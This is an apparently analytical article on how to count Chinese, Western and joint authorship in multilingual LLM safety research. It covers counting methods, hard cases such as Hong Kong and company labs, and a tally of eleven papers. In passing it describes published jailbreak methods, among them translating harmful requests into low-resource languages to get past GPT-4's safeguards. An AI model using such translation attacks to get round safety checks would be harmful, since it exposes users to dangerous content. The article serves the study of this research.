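# Who writes multilingual AI safety papers: the evidence on co-authorship between China and the West

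## What counts as a Chinese, Western or joint paper

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Qwen, learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly through methods designed for English, and their safeguards are often weaker in other languages. Multilingual safety research studies that problem. Groups in China and in Western countries both work on it, and some papers have authors from both. Nobody appears to have published a count of these joint papers, and anyone making one would first have to decide what makes a paper Chinese. Hard cases include a university in Hong Kong, a Microsoft lab in Beijing, and a doctoral student from Hangzhou who spends a year in Pittsburgh. Because the field is small, how these cases are classified can change the count a good deal.

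Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful. They sort the literature into four themes: methods for making models safe, risks that appear in other languages, benchmarks (standard test sets) that measure those risks, and whether safety training in one language carries over to another. Much of the work concerns low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train on. Some failures are as much cultural as linguistic. In one case from the review, a model answering in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The field also includes studies of Chinese alone, which matters for a count by country. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual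 LLM Safety Research*, describe safety research as English-centric, and by that standard a Beijing lab testing models in Chinese is doing non-English work.

### Counting papers by country

An author's country is usually that of their affiliation, the institution they name on the paper. *Documentation*, for the Research Almanac, gives this rule. The Almanac comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If Jane Smith publishes a paper from the University of Texas and then moves to the University of Tokyo, her old paper still counts as American and her new ones count as Japanese, even if she grew up in Chicago.

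Whole counting, also known as full counting, credits every country on a paper with one full paper. Fractional counting divides one paper's credit among them. *Publications Output*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), illustrates both with a paper by two researchers in Oslo, one in London and one in Washington state. Norway, the UK and the United States each get one paper under whole counting. Under fractional counting, Norway gets half a paper and the other two get a quarter each.

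For a set of $N$ papers, let $a_p$ be the number of authors on paper $p$, and $a_{p,c}$ the number of those authors in country $c$. Then:

- The whole count $W_c$ is the number of papers with $a_{p,c} > 0$.
- The fractional count is $F_c = \sum_p a_{p,c}/a_p$.
- The participation share is $100\% \times W_c/N$, the percentage of papers with at least one author from the country.

Fractional counts add up to $N$, but whole counts add up to more if any paper is shared between countries. For 2018, NCSES credits the United States with 549,000 publications by whole counting and 423,000 by fractional counting. The gap can be proportionally much wider for a single institution. Nature Index's *The University of Hong Kong (HKU)* gives the university 20 papers in *ACS Nano* over one year, but a fractional share of 3.93.

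Credit for a paper can also be split equally between countries, regardless of how many authors each has. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020), a review, finds that a simple division into full and fractional counting doesn't cover the methods in use. The choice of method also depends on what one wants to measure. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes the argument that full and fractional counting measure different concepts, with full counting measuring participation.

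Neither method gives the number of joint papers directly. ETO puts the participation share of the United States in English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 at 21%, and China's at 12%. Papers with authors in both countries are in both figures, and from the two percentages alone the overlap could be anything from nothing to the whole of China's 12%. To get it, one needs a third number:

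$$J = W_{\text{China}} + W_{\text{West}} - W_{\text{China or West}}$$

Here $J$ is the number of joint papers, and the last term is the number of papers with at least one author in China or the West. $W_{\text{West}}$ must be a count for the West as a whole, so that a paper with authors in Paris and Boston counts once. A table that lists Western countries separately can't supply this count, because it doesn't show how many of its American papers are also British.

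The other common tool is the co-authorship network, a graph whose nodes are authors, institutions or countries and whose links are shared papers. In a network of countries, the weight of a link is usually the number of papers the two countries share. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* defines a country's degree as the number of other countries it is linked to, and its strength as the sum of the weights of those links. In ETO's cross-border data, according to its *Documentation*, a paper with authors at New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once toward each of three links (US–UK, US–China and China–UK). Adding the US–China and China–UK figures to get a total for China and the West therefore counts that paper twice.

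Large collaborations distort such networks further. In one analysis of university co-authorship, *Constructing bibliometric networks* (2016) found that a few papers with very many universities dominated the results under full counting, and that fractional counting strongly reduced their effect. NCSES uses fractional counting for a country's output and whole counting for its collaborations, and warns that the resulting values are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other would not give a joint share.

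### The classes and the hard cases

The classification that follows from all this goes by the location of the institutions on the paper:

- **Chinese-only:** every author names institutions in mainland China and nowhere else.
- **Western-only:** every author names institutions in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand and nowhere else.
- **Joint:** the paper has at least one mainland Chinese and at least one Western affiliation. Authors from further countries make no difference.
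- **Third-country:** everything else. A third-country institution is in neither mainland China nor the West, such as a university in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. It may appear alone, with Chinese partners or with Western ones.

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues belongs in the last class. Its authors work in Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa, the United States and Europe, so it is neither Western-only nor a joint Chinese-Western paper.

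Hong Kong is part of China but not of the mainland, and sources disagree about how to classify it. The British Council's *Research Activity in Review* uses "China" for the mainland only and lists Hong Kong beside Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), from the US think tank MacroPolo, treated institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese. According to ETO's *Documentation*, special administrative regions such as Hong Kong "may or may not appear" separately in its underlying database. Under the classification above, a Hong Kong university is a third-country institution, though the label is awkward. The choice changes how some papers are classified but not others. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, a tally for a leading machine-learning conference, codes Hong Kong separately. One paper in it has authors in China, Hong Kong and the United States, and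 is joint under either rule. Another has authors only in China and Hong Kong, so it is Chinese-only if Hong Kong counts as China and third-country if it doesn't.

An author with two affiliations counts for both places. If one person lists both Peking University and Stanford, the paper is joint, even if that person wrote it alone. This is a problem because joint papers are meant to show that people in two places worked together. Fractional counting can reduce this problem by giving each country half of the author's credit, but databases handle such cases differently. Hung acknowledges in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that fractional counting does not fully resolve these cases and that the records may be inconsistent.

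Many double affiliations don't change a paper's class because both universities are in the same country. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) found that, among authors with several affiliations in 1996–1999, the share with one abroad ranged from 18% in the United States to 75% in Romania. Those figures are old and cover science in general. A few affiliations may also be listed for strategic reasons. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025) quotes earlier work describing a sudden rise in multiple affiliations, especially across countries, as a possible sign of strategy.

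The class of a visiting student's paper can depend on which affiliation the student lists. Suppose a doctoral student from Zhejiang University does the work for a paper during a year at Carnegie Mellon, and the co-authors are all at Carnegie Mellon. The paper is joint if the student lists only Zhejiang, but Western-only if the student lists only Carnegie Mellon. A footnote saying that the work took place during a visit or an internship is useful information about the collaboration, but it doesn't change the class because it isn't an affiliation. NCSES notes that authors may have moved or may hold honorary posts, so the listed address is only a fair guide to where the research happened.

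Microsoft Research Asia can be classified by where its staff work or by where its parent company is based. MacroPolo went by headquarters and counted the lab's Beijing staff as working for an American institution. A paper by the Beijing lab and Tsinghua University is Chinese-only by location but joint by headquarters, while one by the Beijing lab and Microsoft's offices near Seattle is joint by location but Western-only by headquarters. Location seems the better rule for a study of cooperation across borders, since it at least describes where people work. Applying it requires knowing the city, which can't be inferred from the lab's name, because Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong.

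Databases can also be inconsistent about which country a company's foreign lab belongs to. ROR, a public registry of research organisations that ETO uses to assign countries, lists Microsoft's Cambridge lab under the UK, with the American company as its parent. But ETO's own ranking of companies has a single entry for Microsoft, under the United States. A paper's country may therefore depend on whether the database matched it to the lab or the company.

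The same rule covers a Chinese company's staff in the United States, such as the US-based team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. They count as Western authors because of their location, so a paper they write with colleagues in Beijing is joint even though everyone on it has the same employer. Many corporate authors give only the company's name, so their location can only be guessed from the country of its headquarters. It would be sensible to mark such papers as uncertain and to report the joint share with and without them.

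### Five invented papers

A small example shows how much these choices can do.

| Paper | Where the authors work | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in mainland China | Chinese-only |
| B | 3 in the United States, 1 in the UK | Western-only |
| C | 3 in mainland China, 2 in the United States | Joint |
| D | 3 in Hong Kong, 1 in the United States | Third-country |
| E | 2 in mainland China, 2 in Singapore | Third-country |

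Mainland China has authors on papers A, C and E, so its whole count is 3. Its fractional count is 1 for paper A, 3/5 for paper C and 2/4 for paper E, which makes 2.1. The same steps for every place give:

| Place | Whole count | Participation share | Fractional count | Fractional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 3 | 60% | 2.10 | 42% |
| United States | 3 | 60% | 1.40 | 28% |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 20% | 0.75 | 15% |
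| Singapore | 1 | 20% | 0.50 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 20% | 0.25 | 5% |
| Sum | 9 | 180% | 5.00 | 100% |

China and the United States tie under whole counting. Under fractional counting, China gets 50% more credit than the United States, mostly because paper A has no foreign authors to share credit with. In the co-authorship network, paper A adds no links, and the other four papers add one link of weight one each (China–US, US–UK, US–Hong Kong and China–Singapore).

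Only paper C is joint, so the joint share is 20%. If Hong Kong counts as China, paper D also becomes joint and the share doubles to 40%. If Singapore counts as Western, as it in effect does when the world is divided into China and everywhere else, paper E becomes joint too.

| Rule | Joint papers | Share of all papers | Share of papers with a Chinese author affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Singapore both third-country | C | 20% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
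| Hong Kong counts as China | C, D | 40% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Singapore counts as Western | C, E | 40% | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Both changes | C, D, E | 60% | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The last column is there because "the joint share" can mean either the proportion of all papers in the field that are joint or how often researchers in China who publish in the field have Western co-authors. The figures in the table range from 20% to 75%, although the papers and affiliations are the same throughout. A sample of five papers exaggerates the effect, but in a real sample of a few dozen, how a handful of Hong Kong and Singapore papers are classified could still change the share noticeably.

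Fractional counts would not help here, because they can be nearly the same with or without cooperation. With both changes made, China has 2.85 papers and the West 2.15. Three purely Chinese papers and two purely Western ones, with no cooperation at all, would give 3 and 2.

### What an affiliation doesn't tell you

A paper's title page lists where each author works, but not their nationality or ethnicity. Authors are counted by affiliation, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as a Western author and a German at Tsinghua as a Chinese one. A Canadian with a Chinese surname may have no connection with China's research system, which is one reason to be wary of inferring origin from names. Even careful sources confuse affiliation with nationality. ETO warns beside its tables that some articles lack information about "author nationality", but the figures are based on the country of the author's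 organisation.

The distinction between where authors come from and where they work matters a great deal in AI, because many Chinese-born researchers work at US institutions. A paper by five Chinese-born researchers at American universities counts as Western-only, whatever ties they keep with colleagues in China. MacroPolo estimated in 2019 that about a quarter of authors at NeurIPS 2018, a leading AI conference, were Chinese-born, and that 59% of these were at US institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The estimate rests on a sample of 69 people and uses the place of their high school or undergraduate college as a proxy for country of origin. MacroPolo also classified institutions by headquarters, so the 59% would include anyone at Microsoft's lab in Beijing and isn't the share who lived in the United States.

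A shared byline is also weak evidence of who did the work. A paper counts as joint if eight students in Shanghai ran every experiment and one professor in London commented on a draft, and it counts equally as joint if two teams planned and wrote everything together for a year. Fractional counting gives London one ninth of the credit in the first case because it assumes that all nine authors contributed equally. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) defends that assumption for large sets, such as all of a country's publications, on the grounds that overestimates on some papers will probably offset underestimates on others. I would not rely on that assumption for a few dozen papers.

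## Systematic reviews of multilingual safety papers

In a systematic review, researchers collect papers by a stated search procedure and record the same facts about each one, so these reviews are the obvious place to look for a count of authors by country. Four reviews of language model safety research pay enough attention to language to be useful here. None reports how many papers come from China, from Western countries or from both, and no other published study seems to do so for multilingual or Chinese-language safety research.

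The closest available count covers AI safety as a whole. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "AI safety" and "safe AI" and analysed 608 records from 1995 to June 2025. Authors in the United States appear on 227 of them (37.3%), those in the United Kingdom on 115 (18.9%) and those in China on 49 (8.1%). Hong Kong is counted separately, with 11. The strongest co-authorship links are among the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The study doesn't report how many papers China shares with Western countries or separate studies of English from studies of other languages.

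These are whole counts, since the top 20 countries alone add up to 716 papers, 108 more than the number of records. Azmi and colleagues nonetheless add the American, British and German shares together and conclude that the three countries account for over 65% of the output, which counts every British-American paper twice. Their search phrases also miss most of the field that matters here. Only five of the 608 records come from the 2024 edition of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language technology, where a paper on jailbreaks in Bengali may never use the words "AI safety". (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.)

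Other studies offer part of what is needed to measure co-authorship between countries. Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, analysed 410 publications on jailbreaks and similar attacks, but their research questions concern growth, venues, citations and themes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps a co-authorship network in which over 80% of collaborations stay within either the safety community or the ethics community. The same method would work for countries. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) covers 682 people who had published at ACL 2022, another leading language technology conference, and assigns all but 32 to the country of their institution, which shows that counting by hand is practical. However, that study covers language technology in general, and a tally of people doesn't show who wrote papers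 with whom.

### English and other languages at ACL conferences

The four reviews mostly record languages, topics and venues. Yong and colleagues drew on papers from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences and workshops, including EMNLP, from 2020 to 2024. They chose these venues because they believe the work there covers more languages than the work at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, read nearly 300 of them, and dropped the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety. Their yearly counts add up to 218 papers.

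The reviewers checked their coding by comparing pairs of annotators four times, on 20 papers each time. The average Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for whether a paper dealt with any language besides English. It was 0.83 for the safety topic, though this varied a good deal from pair to pair. For the lists of languages, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of languages on both annotators' lists divided by the number on either, and got 0.96. The language figures are therefore fairly solid for the papers in the sample, and the larger uncertainty is about which papers were included.

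| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or with English | Gap | Share of papers with other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14.3% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27.3% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15.4% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 23.5% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 22.9% |
| All years | 169 | 49 | 120 | 22.5% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between English-only papers and papers with other languages. In absolute numbers, the gap grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. They also write that the growth is disproportionately in English-only research, but their figures don't really support this. Between 2023 and 2024, English-only papers multiplied by about 4.5 and the others by about 4.4, so the share of papers with other languages stayed at about 23%. The percentages for 2020 to 2022 are based on 7 to 13 papers a year, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

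Chinese is the second most studied language, appearing in about a tenth as many papers as English. Of the 218 papers, 169 study only English, so English appears in between 169 and 218 papers and Chinese in roughly 20, mostly alongside other languages. That is a small sample for estimating the share co-written by researchers in China and the West. If someone did check who wrote those 20 papers, reclassifying one paper would change the share by five percentage points.

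Within ACL, a quarter of the papers on a single non-English language appeared at workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers. If papers on Chinese alone follow this pattern, a count limited to the main conferences would miss a larger share of them than of English-only papers.

### Two reviews of work beyond English

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) excluded English-only studies from *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and searched beyond ACL. Their Google Scholar query in May 2025 returned about 2,500 results. They read the results until two pages in a row had nothing relevant, which happened at page ten, and selected 43 papers. They added 19 from an earlier review of safety datasets and 10 from an AI search tool. After removing duplicates, they read 68 papers in full and kept 43 of those 68. Because they stopped at page ten, the sample depends heavily on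 how Google Scholar ranks its results.

The 43 papers cover 111 languages and date from June 2021 to June 2025, with noticeably more from late 2023 onward. Chinese is the most frequent language apart from English, with 22 mentions, followed by French with 19 and Italian with 18. The reviewers count Simplified and Traditional Chinese as one language because not every paper states which it used, so the 22 mentions may include Chinese as written in Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as in mainland China.

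The reviewers filled in a form for each paper, and their appendix lists its 40 fields, which include the dataset's licence and the models that did worst on the dataset. Apart from the names in the citation, the form has nothing about the paper's authors, such as their institutions or countries. The reviewers put the extracted data in a public online dashboard, so adding those columns would only require reading 43 title pages.

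Lemofouet and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv, and found about 1,500 records. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a program that filtered by year and keyword cut these to 242. They then used Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to screen each of those against the inclusion criteria, which left 70. After checking the results by hand, they ended with 50. They report that none of the papers excluded by Claude proved useful.

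The review's criteria admit only papers written in English. Those papers can formally cover any non-English language, which is a broader scope than the review's title suggests. In practice, a study of Chinese alone was unlikely to be included. The search terms include Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, and the instructions to Claude described a review of low-resource and African languages, whereas Mandarin is one of the standard examples of a high-resource language. Studies of China's minority languages had a better chance, and the review discusses a training dataset in Tibetan. The review counts languages and types of study, but not authors or countries.

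### The review that recorded institutions

One of the four, *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), has data on where authors work. It covers 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. The team started with 44 datasets they already knew, got 51 more by advertising the list on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following up references. Of these datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, 10 are only in Chinese, and five are each in one other language. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages.

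For each dataset they noted 23 facts, including the institutions of all the authors. There are 156 institutions in total, and 101 of them appear on just one dataset. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI lead with 15 datasets each, ahead of Berkeley with 14 and the University of Washington and Meta with 13. According to the text, the twenty most prolific institutions are all American except for four:

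- Bocconi University in Milan, where three of the review's four authors work, with 11 datasets
- the University of Oxford, with 5
- the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with 4
- Tsinghua University, with 4

A table in the same review also lists Alibaba with 4 datasets. The text doesn't mention Alibaba among the exceptions, perhaps because several institutions tie at the bottom of the top twenty.

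This is better evidence about authors than the other three reviews offer, but it doesn't give a share for China. The numbers are whole counts, and the published figures don't show whether Tsinghua's four datasets had Western co-authors. A ranking of institutions also favours countries whose output is concentrated in a few institutions. If Chinese work on safety datasets is spread over many universities with one or two datasets each, nearly all of it would be outside the top twenty.

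Röttger and colleagues suggest that the shortage of non-English datasets partly reflects who publishes them. The list of leading institutions makes this plausible, but the paper doesn't break the languages down by institution.

Someone else could measure co-authorship between China and the West, because the review's spreadsheet is public. It lists the languages and institutions for every dataset, so they would only need to assign a country to each of the 156 institutions and count the joint papers among the 31 datasets that cover languages other than English. The result would be rough because the spreadsheet doesn't give the institutions' cities or link them to individual authors, which makes company labs and double affiliations hard to classify. The sample is also small, though 31 datasets are probably enough to distinguish a joint share of 10% from one of 50%.

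### How the filters change the mix of authors

Each review's selection rules make it more likely to include some kinds of author team than others, so the authorship of the sampled papers may not reflect that of the field as a whole.

Krasnodębska and colleagues say they omitted papers on a single language because such papers resemble the rest in their data construction and findings. They didn't apply the rule strictly, since ten of their datasets cover one language and they discuss several Chinese-only benchmarks. Still, the rule will have removed some Chinese-language work, probably the part with the fewest Western co-authors. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for Chinese, shows what such work can look like. It criticizes an earlier Chinese-English benchmark for using risk categories that don't follow Chinese regulatory standards. A project built around those standards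 is less useful to a Western lab than a comparison of ten languages.

Suppose, for example, that researchers in mainland China have written 30 papers in the field. Fifteen cover only Chinese, and 2 of those have Western co-authors. The other 15 cover several languages, and 6 of those have Western co-authors. The true share of papers with Western co-authors is 8 out of 30, or 27%, but a reviewer who excludes the single-language papers would find 6 out of 15, or 40%.

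Focusing on low-resource languages removes most work on Chinese alone, which lowers China's participation share, whatever the effect on the joint share. An author count for the 50 studies in Lemofouet and colleagues' review would show who works on the safety of under-served languages, but it would be a poor guide to how much Chinese researchers contribute to non-English safety in general.

The restriction to ACL venues is easier to check, because the other reviews list where their papers appeared. Of the 43 papers that Krasnodębska and colleagues kept, 17 appeared at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL, in their Findings volumes or at their workshops, and 13 were preprints. Of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review, 68 appeared at ACL venues and 28 only as preprints. In both cases, a search limited to ACL venues would have missed more than half of what the review included. Yong and colleagues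 acknowledge that they will have missed preprints and papers from machine-learning conferences.

An ACL search misses both preprints and journals published in Chinese. The effect on the mix of authors is hard to judge for preprints, since anyone can post them, but clearer for the journals. Few of their papers are likely to have an author based in the West, so leaving them out lowers the number of papers with authors only in China and raises the apparent share of joint papers. The other reviews don't fill this gap. One admits only papers in English, another ran its Google Scholar query in English, and the large bibliographic databases have similar gaps. Lemofouet and colleagues note that their restriction to English may exclude locally published research.

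Röttger and colleagues avoided keyword searches because many relevant datasets never mention "safety", which is a fair objection to the filter that Yong and colleagues used. But Röttger's team probably missed some Chinese work, because they asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which the Chinese government blocks, and required datasets to be available on GitHub or Hugging Face, two American platforms. They will have found some Chinese work by following up references, since researchers in China read and cite the same papers as everyone else.

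Newer work is missing as well. Three of the four samples end in December 2024 or mid-2025, and the fourth is the one on low-resource languages. *CHILLGuard* dates from June 2026, and *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, a benchmark for the risks that chatbots pose to Chinese teenagers, dates from September 2026. The benchmark's reference list includes earlier Chinese tests such as CValues, ChineseSafe and CHiSafetyBench, so there is an established line of work on Chinese alone. Nobody has measured how big it is, and *CHILLGuard* still describes Chinese-specific safety datasets as limited.

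Combining the four samples into a larger one would require removing the overlaps. Krasnodębska and colleagues took 19 of their candidate papers from Röttger and colleagues' list. XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages, appears in three of the reviews, and Yong and colleagues reanalyse its scores in the fourth.

### Studying Chinese and working in China

Even a complete and unbiased list of papers on Chinese would not show which countries the authors work in, because testing a model in Chinese doesn't require being in China or even knowing the language. Krasnodębska and colleagues name eight studies that built their multilingual test data entirely by machine translation, and one dataset in Röttger and colleagues' review used it to cover 106 languages. Chinese may be just one of many languages in such a study, and the team may have no Chinese speaker. A team in Melbourne or Abu Dhabi can also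 write a careful Chinese benchmark from scratch.

Labs in China also study languages other than Chinese. If a lab in Shanghai works on jailbreaks in Thai and Swahili, its paper adds to China's output but not to the count of papers on Chinese. A paper from the same lab that tests only English isn't multilingual safety research, so no count of the field would include it.

The relation between the two counts is simple to write down. Let $N$ be the number of multilingual safety papers in a sample and $L$ the number that cover Chinese. Let $a$ be the proportion of those $L$ papers with an author in mainland China, and $b$ the same proportion for the rest. China's whole count is then:

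$$W_{\text{China}} = aL + b(N - L)$$

In the sample of ACL papers, $N$ is 49 and $L$ is roughly 20. If 80% of the papers on Chinese and 10% of the others have a mainland author, China's count is about 19. If the proportions are 40% and 5%, it is about 9. Both counts are consistent with the review by Yong and colleagues, which gives $N$ and a rough $L$ but neither $a$ nor $b$. Neither count shows how many of those papers are joint, and finding that out requires reading their title pages.

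## Author affiliations in eleven multilingual safety studies

This small count of joint papers is based on the title pages of the eleven papers that Lemofouet and colleagues discuss under two headings of their review, "Cross-Lingual Jailbreaks" and "Global Multilingual Safety Benchmarks". Using their list prevents the counter from picking papers to suit a conclusion, and readers can check the result against the same papers.

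Six of the studies are about attacks. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu, which often got them past GPT-4's safeguards. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. *The Language Barrier*, by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), traced the weakness in low-resource languages to pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) changed how models classified Polish texts by altering a few characters. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), tested two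 jailbreaks in ten languages. *IndicJR*, by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), is a set of 45,000 jailbreak prompts in 12 South Asian languages.

The other five built test sets. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which covers 14 kinds of safety problem. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, adapted and native texts in 12 languages. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter trained for 17 languages and a test set released with it. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses 425,000 prompts, mostly from web pages, to test how readily models continue them with toxic text. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives its test questions from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions.

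The count covers ten of the eleven. *IndicJR* has no class in the table because its authors' affiliations remain unchecked.

| Study | First posted | Institutions | Places | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 2023 | Brown University | United States | Western-only |
| Deng and colleagues (MultiJail) | 2023 | Alibaba DAMO Academy, Singapore; Nanyang Technological University; Hupan Lab, Hangzhou; Chinese University of Hong Kong | Singapore, mainland China, Hong Kong | Third-country |
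| Wang and colleagues (XSafety) | 2023 | Chinese University of Hong Kong; Tencent AI Lab; Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen | Hong Kong, mainland China | Third-country |
| Shen and colleagues | 2024 | Johns Hopkins University; University of Pennsylvania; Ohio State University | United States | Western-only |
| Jain and colleagues (PolygloToxicityPrompts) | 2024 | Carnegie Mellon University; University of Virginia; Allen Institute for AI | United States | Western-only |
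| Kumar and colleagues (PolyGuard) | 2025 | Carnegie Mellon University; University of Washington; IIT Gandhinagar; University of Virginia; Allen Institute for AI | United States, India | Third-country |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | 2025 | NASK National Research Institute, Warsaw | Poland | Western-only |
| Ning and colleagues (LinguaSafe) | 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Shanghai Jiao Tong University; Tsinghua University; Fudan University | Mainland China | Chinese-only |
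| Atil and colleagues | 2025 | Penn State University; Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | United States | Western-only |
| Zhao and colleagues (BabelSafe) | 2026 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign; University of Chicago; Fudan University | United States, mainland China | Joint |
| *IndicJR* | 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not coded |

Five of the ten papers are Western-only, three are third-country, one is Chinese-only and one is joint. The joint paper, *BabelSafe*, has three authors in Illinois and one, Xingjun Ma, at Fudan University in Shanghai. If the eleventh paper, *IndicJR*, is also joint, the joint share is 2 in 11 (18%). Otherwise it is 1 in 11 (9%).

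Mainland Chinese institutions appear on four papers and Western ones on seven. Every paper has at least one or the other, so the formula for joint papers gives 4 + 7 − 10 = 1, which matches the table. China's participation share is therefore 40%. Its fractional share is about 21%, assuming that each author's credit is split equally between their affiliations and that the Tencent authors worked in Shenzhen. LinguaSafe counts as one full paper toward that share, XSafety as 0.57, and MultiJail and BabelSafe as a quarter each.

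All ten papers except the Polish study include Chinese among the languages they test. Only four of those nine have an author at a mainland Chinese institution, so in this list a study's language is a poor guide to where its authors work.

### Papers that were hard to classify

MultiJail is the hardest paper to classify. All four authors list a Singapore institution first. Two of them, Wenxuan Zhang and Lidong Bing, list Alibaba's DAMO Academy in Singapore first and Hupan Lab in Hangzhou second, and those second affiliations are the paper's only formal link with mainland China. If Singapore counted as Western, the paper would change from third-country to Western-only when classified by first affiliations, and to joint when classified by all affiliations.

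XSafety lists both the Chinese University of Hong Kong and its Shenzhen campus, so it has authors in Hong Kong and on the mainland. Five of its seven authors list Tencent AI Lab, but the title page gives no city for the lab. The table places it in Shenzhen, where Tencent has its headquarters. If any of those five worked at an American office, the paper would be joint, and the number of joint papers would rise from one to two. Leaving XSafety out because of this uncertainty gives one joint paper in nine, or 11%.

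PolyGuard counts as third-country only because Himanshu Beniwal lists IIT Gandhinagar in India as well as the University of Virginia. The other six authors are all at American institutions. Under a looser rule, such as classifying papers by the location of most authors, PolyGuard would be Western-only. The Western-only share would then rise from 50% to 60%, and the joint share would not change.

PolygloToxicityPrompts shows no visible affiliation mark for one of its six authors, Samuel Gehman. All three institutions on the title page are American, so classing the paper as Western-only is reasonable, but a strict coder would record Gehman's location as missing.

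BabelSafe has changed since the review appeared. Lemofouet and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, ML-Bench, with five authors and 14 languages. The current version lists four authors, without Yu-Gang Jiang, and has 13 language settings. It is a joint paper, so the earlier version, with the same four authors plus Jiang, was joint too, unless any of the four have changed affiliations since. In a larger count, though, some papers will change class between the preprint and the published version, so the coder has to decide in advance which one to read.

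Footnotes on three of the title pages also describe moves between institutions. Berk Atil did the work for the ten-language jailbreak study while interning at the University of Southern California, three XSafety authors were interns at Tencent, and Yue Deng was in a joint doctoral programme run by DAMO Academy and Nanyang Technological University. As far as the title pages show, none of these moves was between mainland China and the West.

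### Changing the rules for Hong Kong and Singapore

| Rule | Western-only | Chinese-only | Joint | Third-country | Joint share of all ten | Joint share of papers with a mainland affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Singapore both third-country | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Hong Kong counts as mainland China | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Singapore counts as Western | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
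| Both changes | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 20% | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Counting Hong Kong as mainland China makes XSafety a Chinese-only paper but doesn't change the share of joint papers, because no paper on the list pairs a Hong Kong institution with a Western one. If Singapore counts as Western, MultiJail becomes a joint paper and the share doubles.

I think the stricter figure describes MultiJail better. Two of its authors work for a Chinese company in Singapore and also list a lab in Hangzhou, which isn't what people usually mean when they ask whether Chinese and Western researchers work together.

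Whichever rule is used, a co-authorship count misses the data, models and methods that the two research communities take from each other. PolyGuard's American and Indian authors built one version of their filter on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and tested it on XSafety and MultiJail. Atil and colleagues used MultiJail's instructions for judging whether an answer is safe. The all-mainland team behind LinguaSafe used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to find harmful texts for its dataset, and compared its work with PolygloToxicityPrompts.

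### How little ten papers can settle

Suppose for a moment that the ten papers were a random sample of the field. A 95% confidence interval would then give a range of true joint shares that are reasonably compatible with finding one joint paper in ten. The textbook method takes the observed share and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives −9% to 29%. A negative share is impossible, so the Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, is a more sensible choice. With $n$ papers, an observed share $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, it is:

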